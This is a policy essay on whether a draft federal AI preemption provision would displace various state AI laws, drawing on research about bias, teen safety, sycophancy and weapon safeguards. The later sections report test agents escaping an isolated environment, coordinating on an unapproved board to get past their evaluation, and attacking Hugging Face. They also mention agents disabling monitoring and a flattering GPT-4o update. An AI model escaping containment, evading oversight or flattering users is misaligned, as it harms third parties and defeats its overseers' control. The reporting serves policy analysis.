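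California's main privacy statute should not be preempted, because it is a law of general applicability. But the state has issued regulations under it that deal specifically with automated decisions, and Bullock expects some of those to be preempted. Chilson accepts that one of them, section 7153, arguably regulates model development, because it covers businesses that process personal information to train decision-making technology.

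A rule written specifically about training is hard to describe as generally applicable, even when it is part of a general privacy code. If section 7153 limits what a business may do during training, it would probably be preempted. If it only requires the business to share information when it supplies the finished technology to others, California could defend it as a rule about distribution. The sponsors' list does not mention these regulations, so a company that relied on the list could wrongly assume that all of California's privacy rules would remain in force.

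### Texas's ban on building certain systems

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) prohibits developing certain AI systems. Bullock's two examples are systems that impersonate a child while describing sexual conduct, and systems developed with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. Because the act forbids *developing* these systems, he thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt it.

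The first of Chilson's two replies is that TRAIGA concerns AI systems, while the draft would bar only rules on AI models. This reply is strong when someone builds the forbidden system on somebody else's finished model. If B instructed its chatbot to pose as a child in sexual conversations, B would violate the Texas law without changing the model's weights, and the draft would let Texas punish B.

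That answer is weaker when the person trains a model. Someone who fine-tunes an image generator on abuse images to produce more of them is developing a model under section 121. Texas would be punishing that person partly for the purpose of the training, and the draft expressly lists setting fine-tuning objectives as development.

Chilson's second reply is that TRAIGA bars the state's attorney general from seeking civil penalties "for an artificial intelligence system that has not been deployed". He concludes that the act "specifically prohibits any enforcement against AI model development", which goes too far. The provision only delays penalties until a system is deployed. The attorney general can then seek a penalty against its maker for having developed it with a forbidden intention. The provision also mentions only civil penalties, which leaves open whether the state could ask a court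 to stop a project before release. And it refers to systems, not models, so Chilson blurs the same distinction he accuses Bullock of missing.

The provision gives Texas more modest help. Since the state can't collect a penalty until somebody deploys the system, it can argue that its law regulates what people release. A court would probably let Texas enforce the ban against most people who build on existing models, and might block it only against people who train or fine-tune one for a forbidden purpose. Even they would gain little, since Texas could still prosecute them under its ordinary criminal law. Trahan's office lists laws on child sexual abuse material among the general laws that the draft would preserve.

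### Idaho's chatbot law

Idaho's SB 1297, the Conversational AI Safety Act, looks safer. Chilson says it applies to operators, meaning those who make a conversational AI service available to the public. They must make disclosures, adopt protocols for users with suicidal thoughts, take measures to protect minors, and provide account and privacy tools. Bullock cites the act as an example of the chatbot laws whose fate he considers uncertain.

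The bill plainly leaves most of these duties to the states, because a company can display a notice or add a privacy setting without changing the model's weights. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also predicts that laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots will be unaffected. The measures to protect minors are the most at risk of preemption, because some might require that the chatbot never produce certain kinds of answers, and it is a technical question whether an operator can guarantee that without retraining the model.

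Chilson also points to a clause under which the act creates no liability for a model's developer when a third party's chatbot service breaks the rules. He calls this "the opposite of a model-development statute". That is correct for company A when B runs the tutor, because Idaho can fine B but can't hold A liable.

But the clause doesn't protect a company that trains a model and also runs its own chatbot on it, as the largest AI companies do. That company is an operator and owes every duty in the act. The clause therefore can't resolve the preemption question for every defendant, but this doesn't make preemption much more likely, since Idaho regulates the company's chatbot service and not its training.

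If B can't fix a dangerous answer with filters or its own fine-tuning, it needs A's help, but under the clause, Idaho's law gives A no reason to provide it. B would have to rely on its contract with A or find another supplier.

### Comparing the lists

Bullock, Chilson and the draft's sponsors all expect it to displace the core of the three frontier laws and at least part of AB 2013. They disagree about the rest because they read the ban differently. Chilson adds little beyond one of California's privacy rules. Bullock adds Colorado's and Texas's laws, with a warning about chatbots. Americans for Responsible Innovation has by far the longest list. It includes state protections for workers, children and artists because the group thinks nobody can meet them without changing how developers train models.

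The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office repeats the words "specifically targeting" from the draft's findings. That wording fits poorly with SB 942's place on Trahan's list, since that law targets what products generate.

The classifications below follow the text of section 121 and assume courts would consider each duty separately. "Disputed" means both sides would have a serious argument.

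| Law | Duty | Party bound | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Falls |
| California SB 53 | Publish basic facts about a model at release | Frontier developers | Survives |
| California SB 53 | Summarize risk assessments at release | Large frontier developers | Falls |
| California SB 53 | Report safety incidents | Frontier developers | Survives for released models; disputed for unreleased ones |
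| California SB 53 | Report on risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Disputed |
| California SB 53 | Protect whistleblowers | Frontier developers, as employers | Survives |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Falls |
| New York RAISE Act | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Frontier developers | Survives for released models; disputed for unreleased ones |
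| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors | Large frontier developers | Falls |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | File ownership and business information | Large frontier developers | Survives |
| California AB 2013 | Post documentation about training data | Developers of generative AI systems or services | Falls |
| California SB 942 | Watermark generated images, audio and video | AI companies with more than a million monthly users | Disputed, but the text favors survival |
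| Colorado SB 26-189 | Follow rules when using automated tools in consequential decisions | Businesses that use the tools | Survives |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Meet duties for makers of decision tools | Developers of the tools or their components | Disputed |
| California privacy rule 7153 | Meet duties connected with training on personal information | Businesses that train decision-making technology | Disputed |
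| Texas TRAIGA | Do not develop systems for certain sexual or deepfake content | People who develop AI systems | Survives for systems built on existing models; disputed for newly trained or fine-tuned models |
| Idaho SB 1297 | Make disclosures, adopt suicide protocols, provide account and privacy tools | Chatbot operators | Survives |
| Idaho SB 1297 | Take measures to protect minors | Chatbot operators | Survives, unless a measure requires retraining, in which case disputed |

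## Can harms that appear in use be prevented without changing the model?

Several of the disputed results depend on whether a company can obey a rule about its product without retraining the model inside it. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks it usually can't, and argues, for instance, that nobody can patch algorithmic discrimination "at the application layer". In *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, Chilson replies that operators can usually comply through controls in the product, such as filters or a system that routes users in crisis to help. Neither cites an experiment, but researchers ran several relevant ones in 2025 and 2026, and the answer depends on the harm.

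### Who can apply which control

Company A has the earliest control, because it chooses the training data. If it leaves out texts about biological weapons, the model learns much less about them. A then trains the model's behavior, for example by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Company B can do this on a smaller scale by fine-tuning the model, if A allows it.

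B can rewrite the model's standing instructions, also called system instructions, in minutes, and can use different instructions for nine-year-old and sixteen-year-old pupils. The model usually follows them, but it is not guaranteed to.

Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that check the messages going into or out of the main model. When one detects a problem, the software can block the answer or display a helpline. Anthropic also uses classifiers to trigger extra instructions during a conversation, and it compares images that people upload to its own products with databases of known child abuse material. B can build or buy a classifier without A's help. Since a classifier is a model, whoever trains it would count as a developer under section 121. A state could therefore probably require B to use a classifier, but not tell the classifier's developer how to train it.

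Many chatbots can search the web or a collection of documents, and B can limit its tutor's searches to, say, approved textbooks. B can also set up accounts that record a pupil's age or give parents some control. The school district can make the ages more reliable by issuing the accounts itself. People can also review what the system does, before a decision takes effect or after someone complains. Anthropic, for instance, has internal procedures for safety concerns that users or outsiders report.

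Another control falls between training and product design. As a model runs, it produces intermediate numbers called activations, and someone with access to them can read or adjust them without changing the weights. A can do this with its own model, but B can do it only if it runs an open model, one whose weights the developer has published.

### Hiring bias

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés and asked whether to interview each candidate. They varied only details that signal race or gender, mainly the name. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and in a simple test these left almost no gap in interview rates between groups. The gaps rose to as much as 12 percentage points when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's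 name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent. Where a gap appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

Next they adjusted the activations. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, they found the activation patterns that distinguished Black from white candidates and men from women. As the model processed each résumé, they shifted each pattern to the midpoint between the two groups. The gap fell below 2.5 points in every test and was usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

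This supports Americans for Responsible Innovation in one respect, since instructions failed and a change inside the model worked. But the change involved no retraining. It required access to the model's activations, which Karvonen and Marks had only for open models. They could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but couldn't correct it this way.

An employer without that access can hide information from the model instead. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models score each one under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with women's names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no significant difference, but deleting the names with separate software removed nearly all of the gap.

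Removing names was bound to eliminate any gap between the male and female versions, because without names they were identical. The method is useful for the same reason, since a model can't respond to a name it never receives. However, GPT-4o unexpectedly refused 42 percent of the redacted requests, so an employer would have to test its own combination of filter and model before using it.

Real résumés also contain clues to an applicant's background other than the name. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymized résumés that still contained subtle cultural clues, and found bias. Asking the models to give reasons reduced the bias in some and increased it in others. Karvonen and Marks likewise found that mentioning a historically Black college could shift a model's decisions. Their adjustment to the activations also reduced that bias, though they had derived the adjustment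 from different data.

Switching to another developer's model may help an employer less than expected. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behavior, and found that post-training made their hiring biases more alike. An applicant who scores poorly with one model may therefore do no better with another. Training contributes to these biases, as Americans for Responsible Innovation believes, even where an employer can reduce them by other means.

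The group's claim that a model that suppresses wages can be fixed only by changing its training is weaker, because an employer can set a minimum that the software's pay suggestions may not go below, or leave pay to a manager.

### Teenagers and people in crisis

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of instructions that tell chatbots how to treat young users. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about subjects such as self-harm, medication and attachment to the chatbot, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. A language model played a teenager aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. In about half of the conversations, the researchers gave the chatbot the user's age range and instructed it to put safety first, discourage emotional dependence and send anyone in immediate danger to emergency help. Another model graded the conversations against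 22 criteria.

The instruction cut the overall failure rate from 43.3 to 24.9 percent. The rate fell from 26 to 5 percent for romantic or sexual boundaries and from 54 to 15 percent for emotional dependence, although many answers about emotional dependence improved only to a partial pass. But when a teenager hinted at suicide, the chatbots failed to respond properly 52 percent of the time with or without the instruction. The instruction worked much better for stopping a chatbot from doing something than for getting it to recognize a danger.

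These rates are worse than what a user would typically experience, because the study counted a chatbot as failing a scenario if it failed any version of it. No real teenagers took part, and the grading model sometimes disagreed with the clinicians. More important for the legal question, the study tested a single instruction and did not test adding a classifier and a crisis banner, so the 52 percent is not a limit on what a product can do.

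Some evidence suggests a classifier would help. Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some chatbots produce before they answer. In 30 percent of opening turns where the teenager had given a warning sign, the reasoning mentioned the sign but did not treat it as a risk. In those cases, a separate classifier that looks only for warning signs could still display a helpline.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the instruction. Without the instruction, failure rates ranged from 14.0 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the best chatbot without it did better than the average chatbot with it. B can't reproduce whatever OpenAI did to get the lower failure rate, but it can buy the safer model if it knows which one that is.

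B also knows things about its users, such as their age, that A may not. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) tested models on questions from children aged 7 to 11. Hints that the user was a child raised the models' scores by 8.6 to 46.8 percent, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9 to 30.4 percent. A tutoring service with school accounts could supply the age automatically. But quality dropped in longer conversations, by as much as 0.959 points on a five-point scale.

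There is also good evidence that training helps. Anthropic tested its models on long conversations about suicide and self-harm, without system instructions so that the results would reflect the models themselves. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56 percent of scenarios and the later Opus 4.5 in 86 percent. Anthropic graded its own models, but the improvement is large. The company also uses product controls for the same harm, including a classifier that triggers a banner listing helplines. Users must state that they are 18 or over, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors.

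Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. Claude offered crisis resources when testers signaled self-harm, and kept doing so when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. Common Sense Media still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because a general assistant can't reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone to outside help.

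A state that wants chatbots to show a crisis line therefore doesn't need to regulate training. But none of these tests suggests that any company can meet a rule requiring chatbots to be *incapable* of encouraging self-harm. Retraining wouldn't guarantee compliance either, so a company would have trouble proving that the rule regulates development under a functional test.

### OpenAI's weekend with a flattering chatbot

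In April 2025 OpenAI had to correct a model that hundreds of millions of people were using. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system instructions, which it said would quickly reduce much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

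OpenAI blamed training. It believed that several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. But the model's instructions may also have contributed. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin as saying that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". That message told the model to adapt to the user over the course of a conversation. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to improve both its training methods and its instructions.

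Changing the instructions was the fastest remedy, but OpenAI evidently didn't think it was enough. It also changed the model by returning to older weights, which required no new training. A state could require the same thing by forbidding companies to keep offering a version that does serious harm, which would be a rule about a product. If B had built its tutor on the flattering version, it could have rewritten its own instructions that night, but it could have gone back to the older model only if A still supplied it.

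### Dangerous knowledge and copied voices

The strongest case for acting during training concerns models whose weights anyone can download. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could keep such a model from learning about biological threats at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and for some they first removed training documents that contained suspicious terms. The strictest filter removed 8 to 10 percent of the documents. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

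On one version of a test about biological threats, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general abilities stayed the same. The researchers then trained them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the missing material, and the filtering still held up far better than safeguards added after training. Once A has published a model's weights, A's filters and account rules do not apply to the copies, so its choices before release matter most.

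*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) refines the method by removing individual words or fragments instead of whole documents, so the model loses less useful knowledge. This worked better on larger models and combined well with safeguards added later. The paper still calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because a filter removes knowledge related to a dangerous ability rather than the ability itself.

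Filtering training data also can't stop a model from using information it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A developer that filters its data therefore still needs to control what the product can look up. The researchers suggest that the provider of a closed model could let only trusted users connect it to databases of sensitive biology.

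The evidence for controls outside the weights is better for closed models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it. None found a single method that made the model answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. In a trial, the system flagged only 0.05 percent of real traffic. According to Anthropic, the first generation of the system had increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percent and computing costs by 23.7 percent.

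Cunningham and colleagues, all of whom work at Anthropic, also say that the strength of such a system depends mainly on its classifiers, not on the model they guard. That contradicts Americans for Responsible Innovation's claim that frontier risks can be reduced only at the development layer. But it doesn't mean that B could run such a system. The best version reads the model's activations as well as its words, so only A, or someone else with access to the model's internals, could run it. A's duty to guard the model would be heavy, but it would come from running a service, not from training the model.

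None of these experiments tested copied voices or faces. Removing an artist's work from the training data, one of the two remedies that Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts, would help when the model learned the voice in training. It would do little about a service that copies a voice from a recording the customer uploads, because a model can use material it is given even if it never trained on it, as O'Brien and colleagues' models did with a passage of text. Such a service could require proof of consent before copying anyone, or refuse to imitate people who have objected. These measures seem practical for a hosted service, but how well they work is an open question, and they would not stop someone who runs a published model at home.

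### When disclosure would be enough

| Harm | What the product can do | What needs access to the model | What the developer could disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring bias | Remove names, compare outcomes, let people decide | Correct for subtler clues | Test results by race, sex and age |
| Emotional dependence and sexual role-play with minors | Check ages, add instructions for minors | Improve behavior that instructions don't fix | Results of tests with simulated minors |
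| Missed signs of suicide risk | Run a classifier, show a helpline | Improve recognition in long conversations | Failure rates for direct and indirect signs |
| Flattery | Change the instructions, return to an older version | Change the reward signals | Testers' warnings, notice of new versions |
| Help with weapons from a closed model | Limit what the model can look up, run separate classifiers | Read activations, filter training data | How well the safeguards held up in tests |
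| Help with weapons from a published model | Very little | Filter training data before release | What the developer removed and tested |
| Copied voices | Require consent, refuse requests | Remove recordings from the training data | Whose recordings the developer used |

Detecting harm requires developers' records less often than Americans for Responsible Innovation argues. Karvonen and Marks found bias in three companies' closed models by changing the names on résumés and counting the models' decisions. The models' stated reasons would not have revealed the bias, because they never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude's decision changed with the candidate's apparent identity. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, as *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

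The argument is much stronger as a claim about causes. Outsiders could see that GPT-4o had started flattering users, but only OpenAI could connect this to its reward signals. OpenAI also knew that some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, and that it had released the update anyway because ordinary users liked it in trials. Its release process had no specific test for flattery. The public learned all this because OpenAI chose to publish it. But the company called its explanation an early assessment, and Americans for Responsible Innovation itself says that developers can't fully explain their models' outputs, so training records would help an investigator but might not settle a case.

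For many purposes, a state wouldn't need to control training if it could get this information. If every developer had to publish results on self-harm, bias and conversations with minors, B could choose a safer model for its tutor. Some developers already publish much of this. A June 2026 report from Anthropic, for example, includes evaluations of child safety, self-harm, disordered eating and bias. An injured user's lawyer could use a record of testers' warnings to show that a company knew about a danger. If developers had to announce each new version, a hospital or school could pause its chatbot when the model changed.

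The Great American AI Act draft would make it hard for states to require some of this disclosure. A state law requiring disclosure of pre-release test results would probably fail for the same reason as California's requirement for summaries of risk assessments. A state could instead require tests of the released model and notice to customers when it changes, because both concern activities after deployment. This would give B most of what it needs to choose a supplier, but it wouldn't reveal the reward signals or the testers' doubts. The draft's federal reports might not reveal them either, because they focus on catastrophic risks and are required only of frontier developers.

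## Where do fine-tuning, open weights, internal use and agents fall?

Section 121 of the Great American AI Act draft puts Washington in charge of what a developer does to a model before deployment and lets the states regulate afterward. This works well enough for a company that trains a model once, releases it and moves on to the next, but less well for customers who retrain models, laboratories that keep models to themselves, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

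### A hospital that retrains a model

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarize patients' records. It downloads a model with public weights and trains it further on several thousand summaries that its doctors wrote. A common method changes the model's answers without changing the downloaded file. It trains a small set of extra weights, which the software combines with the originals whenever the model runs.

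The House of Representatives draft defines a model as the weights behind "a particular mathematical function", so the combination is very likely a new model, and the hospital is its developer. The draft sets no minimum amount of retraining. It covers anyone who "fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies" the weights, and the word "otherwise" suggests that fine-tuning always counts as substantial. European law, by contrast, treats a customer as a model's provider only if the customer changes the model significantly.

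The draft would therefore preempt a state rule requiring hospitals to test retrained weights for racial bias before doctors used them. No federal rule would replace it, because the hospitals aren't frontier developers.

Section 121 doesn't require an outside customer, so the hospital's tool would probably count as deployed when the first doctor opened it. From then on, the state could regulate how doctors relied on it. The state could also make the hospital test the whole tool before using it on patients, as it could with company B's tutor. State malpractice and medical privacy laws would apply throughout.

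The hospital could instead have left the weights unchanged and had the software find relevant records and add them to the model's instructions. Doctors might not notice the difference, but the hospital would not be a developer, and the state could regulate all of its work. This could give hospitals a legal reason to choose retraining, but the advantage is probably too small to justify the cost.

### When does version two begin?

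Developers often keep training a model after its release, using customers' conversations and ratings, and then serve the updated model under the same product name. OpenAI did this with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

If a model is a set of weights, changing the weights makes a different model. Version two would then have its own development period, and a state could not tell the company how to test the new weights before their release. The state might reply, as it might about company B's fine-tuning, that the retraining came after an earlier model was deployed. But companies make many of their models by training earlier ones further, so this argument would let states regulate much of the training in the country, and a court would probably reject it.

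States could enact only part of some policies. Suppose a state wanted to keep children's conversations with chatbots out of training data. It could forbid chatbot companies to store them, because storing conversations is part of running the service. But a special rule against training on conversations the companies already held would regulate development.

The draft also assumes that training stops before use begins. Researchers are working on models that keep learning, so their weights change as people use them. A company would be developing and deploying such a model at the same time, and a court would have no obvious point at which federal authority ends and state authority begins. Most chatbots now use a simpler method to remember users, in which software saves notes as text and adds them to the model's input later. This leaves the weights unchanged, so states remain free to regulate.

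Washington would still oversee some changes to frontier models after release. Section 101 of the draft defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature, that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A state could regulate the same feature as part of a product. It is reasonable for both governments to review a risky new feature, but this arrangement doesn't divide authority by layer.

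### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights has deployed it under either of the draft's definitions, because anyone can now copy it. Deciding beforehand whether the model is safe enough to publish counts as development, so Washington regulates that decision. The states gain authority when the original developer has lost most of its control over the model.

A state could still regulate the people who host, offer or run the model. For instance, it could require a website to take down a version adapted to make fake nude images.

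Someone who fine-tunes an open model until it stops refusing dangerous requests is a developer under section 121. A state law against removing a model's safeguards this way would specifically regulate fine-tuning, so the draft would probably preempt it. The federal duties would not apply to a hobbyist. The state could punish the person for distributing the result or using it to commit a crime, but it could not use a special AI law to punish them for making it. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, and they could fix it with another exception.

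The draft appears to let a state stop a developer from publishing weights, because publication happens "upon" deployment, which the draft leaves to the states. But if a state allowed publication only of models that refused certain requests, a developer could comply only through training, because safeguards outside the weights might not stay with the file. A court that looked at the rule's effect would probably find that it regulated development. For frontier models, the draft also lists the release of weights as an example of substantial modification, so the federal government would have its own reason to examine the decision to publish.

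### One company that trains the model and runs the chatbot

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT, writes their instructions and runs the service. Because section 121 classifies activities rather than companies, Washington would regulate how OpenAI trains its models, and the states would regulate the product. A state could bar OpenAI from sending teenagers messages that urge them to come back and chat, but not from rewarding a model during training for keeping teenagers in conversation, even though both rules target the same harm.

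Lawsuits under general law avoid some of this sorting. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued several OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) lists the legal theories as deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. These claims rest on a consumer protection statute and common law, which section 121 would leave in force. Florida can sue without first establishing whether a bad answer came from the weights or the instructions, though it may need to establish this by trial. By mid-November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

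Under a special chatbot statute, an integrated company could argue in its defense that the chatbot's behavior came from training and that the state was therefore regulating development. Company B, which bought its model from company A, would find this harder to prove. The integrated company would also hold nearly all the evidence on the point. Courts should be wary of this defense, because a company could otherwise shield its product from state law by building safeguards into the model's weights instead of around them.

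### Models that never leave the laboratory

Developers use new models internally to write code, run experiments and look for flaws before releasing them, and they never release some models. Under section 101, a frontier model is deployed only when a third party gets it, so a federal duty that starts with deployment would never start for a model that only employees use. The duty to report incidents would still apply, because the draft counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident whether or not the developer has released it.

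Section 121 has no third-party requirement, so a state could argue that a company deploys a model by making it available to its own staff. Ordinary usage supports this. Boone, for example, refers to "internally deployed agents" when describing an October OpenAI disclosure about agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

But then development would end before the company had finished testing the model. Early access for outside testers raises the same problem. A court would more likely hold that internal testing comes before deployment and is Washington's to regulate.

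Other internal work is harder to classify. If employees use an unreleased model to answer customers' emails, that work isn't comparable to training or testing the model. A state rule about those emails might therefore fall outside the ban, even though the company had never deployed the model. But if the company uses the model to help train its successor, that use is part of developing the successor, and the ban would probably block a state law restricting it.

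On this reading, only Washington could make special rules for the internal work that worries safety researchers most. Federal audits would cover this work, and CAISI could penalize a developer that failed to hire an auditor or withheld records. But Bullock points out that a developer that met those requirements might not have to do anything meaningful about the auditor's recommendations.

### Agents

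An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, with a goal and tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model chooses a step, the software carries it out and reports the result, and the model chooses the next step. A model that can only produce text in a chat window could, as an agent, spend money if someone connected the same model to a payment card.

What an agent does therefore depends on its weights, its instructions, its tools and permissions, and any other agents it can communicate with. Only the weights count as a model, so a state could require agents to get a user's approval before buying anything, or require companies to log what their agents do. Company B could comply with either rule without retraining. A rule that an agent must never exceed its instructions would be harder to defend, for the same reason as a rule that a chatbot must be incapable of encouraging self-harm.

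When a developer connects an unreleased model to tools for testing, the classification changes. The tools still aren't part of the model, but evaluating a model before deployment counts as development. The same software could therefore fall under federal authority while a developer is testing it and under state authority when a shop uses it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents running on the models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. As KQED explains, OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to leave the environment or break into another company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

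METR, which evaluates AI models, gave an outside account of the hack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had coordinated the hack on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and roughly 700 directly attacked Hugging Face. The agents were trying to work out how to get past the evaluation.

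Because this behavior depended partly on the agents' ability to communicate, testing a single copy of the model might not have revealed it, so the test environment mattered to a regulator as much as the weights did.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal research prototype "not intended for release". The model affected third parties even though OpenAI had not provided it to any of them. Neither a rule about products nor a federal rule that began with deployment would have covered it.

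The reporting duty in California's SB 53 was also a poor fit, because the incident was a break-in to a company's computers, not an injury or death. The state could have relied on the act's provision about models that deceive their developers, but it would have had to prove that the deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

State officials from both parties responded. On August 4 a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on the letterhead of Iowa's Republican attorney general (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama's Republican attorney general then issued a subpoena, complaining of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, opened a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena at the end of September,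 and sued on November 16.

### California's legal theories

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two state laws, neither specific to AI.

California's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it tested models in secure environments with constant oversight, when it was breaking its own policies and missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards during training and experiments, though it includes them in the models it releases.

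The other theory is public nuisance, which broadly means an unreasonable interference with the community's rights or safety. A factory that poisons a town's air is a traditional example. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

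California wants a judge to impose penalties on OpenAI, order it to change its practices and make it give up profits from the risky conduct. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. California's claims remain allegations, and OpenAI had not yet had a chance to defend itself in court by early December.

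### Would section 121 stop the suit?

The nuisance claim is mostly about development. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without the necessary safeguards. A judge would probably regard the security of a test as part of the test, though the state could argue that securing a test computer isn't something a company does to a model. The claim about misleading statements is not mostly about development, for the same reason that SB 53's rule against such statements would probably survive.

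California could concede that the suit concerns development and still win on preemption. Section 121 would displace only laws "specifically regulating" model development, and the state is suing under laws that also apply to bakeries and oil refineries. The exception for laws of general applicability would clearly protect the unfair competition claim. But the unfair competition law lets the state sue over violations of other laws, so if California relied on a breach of an SB 53 safety framework, that part of the claim would depend on a duty the draft had preempted.

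For the nuisance claim, California would also cite the exception for any "remedy existing under the common law". OpenAI could answer that the remedy is statutory, since California put its nuisance law into its Civil Code in the nineteenth century. That would help OpenAI little, because a nuisance statute that covers all kinds of dangerous conduct is itself a law of general applicability. OpenAI might also argue that the remedy did not already exist, because nobody had used nuisance law against software testing before. But the exception preserves remedies rather than particular uses of them, and courts have for centuries ordered people to stop nuisances.

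A more serious objection would be that state law obstructs the rest of a federal scheme, as Honda argued in *Geier*. Here the scheme would be the system of audits, in which auditors would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The draft defines that level by weighing a model's expected benefits against its risks. If an auditor had approved OpenAI's testing, the company could argue that a California judge was weighing those benefits and risks differently.

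The draft's definition of catastrophe weakens that argument because it covers only risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. An auditor could find that OpenAI had controlled those risks without reaching a conclusion about smaller break-ins, so an order meant to prevent the smaller ones would not contradict the auditor. California's suit would therefore probably survive, although OpenAI could contest an order that also dictated how it managed catastrophic risk.

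A court could then do what the legislature could not, as with damages over training data. The draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to keep hacking tests off the internet, but Bonta could ask a judge to order OpenAI to do the same. A lawsuit has some safeguards that a statute lacks, since the state must first prove that a particular company's conduct is unlawful. It is also slower and less predictable, and the order would bind only OpenAI. State officials would have more reason to sue if Congress blocked the laws that Bullock expects states to pass as the risks grow.

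Private groups have begun to use the courts too. On September 29, a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). On November 12, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in a California state court to halt the development of advanced AI. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence that AI systems have circumvented safety controls credible but the claims about existential threats speculative.

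The nonprofits may well lose, but if they won under general law or the common law, a single state judge could stop training runs that serve the whole country. Supporters of the split want to take that kind of power over other states away from state legislatures. The draft's exceptions don't distinguish an order to stop training from damages for an injured customer. Congress could preserve damages and leave orders about how to train or test a model to federal regulators, but it would then need to give those regulators clear power to act when a developer loses control of a model it never meant to release.

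## Which models and companies count as frontier?

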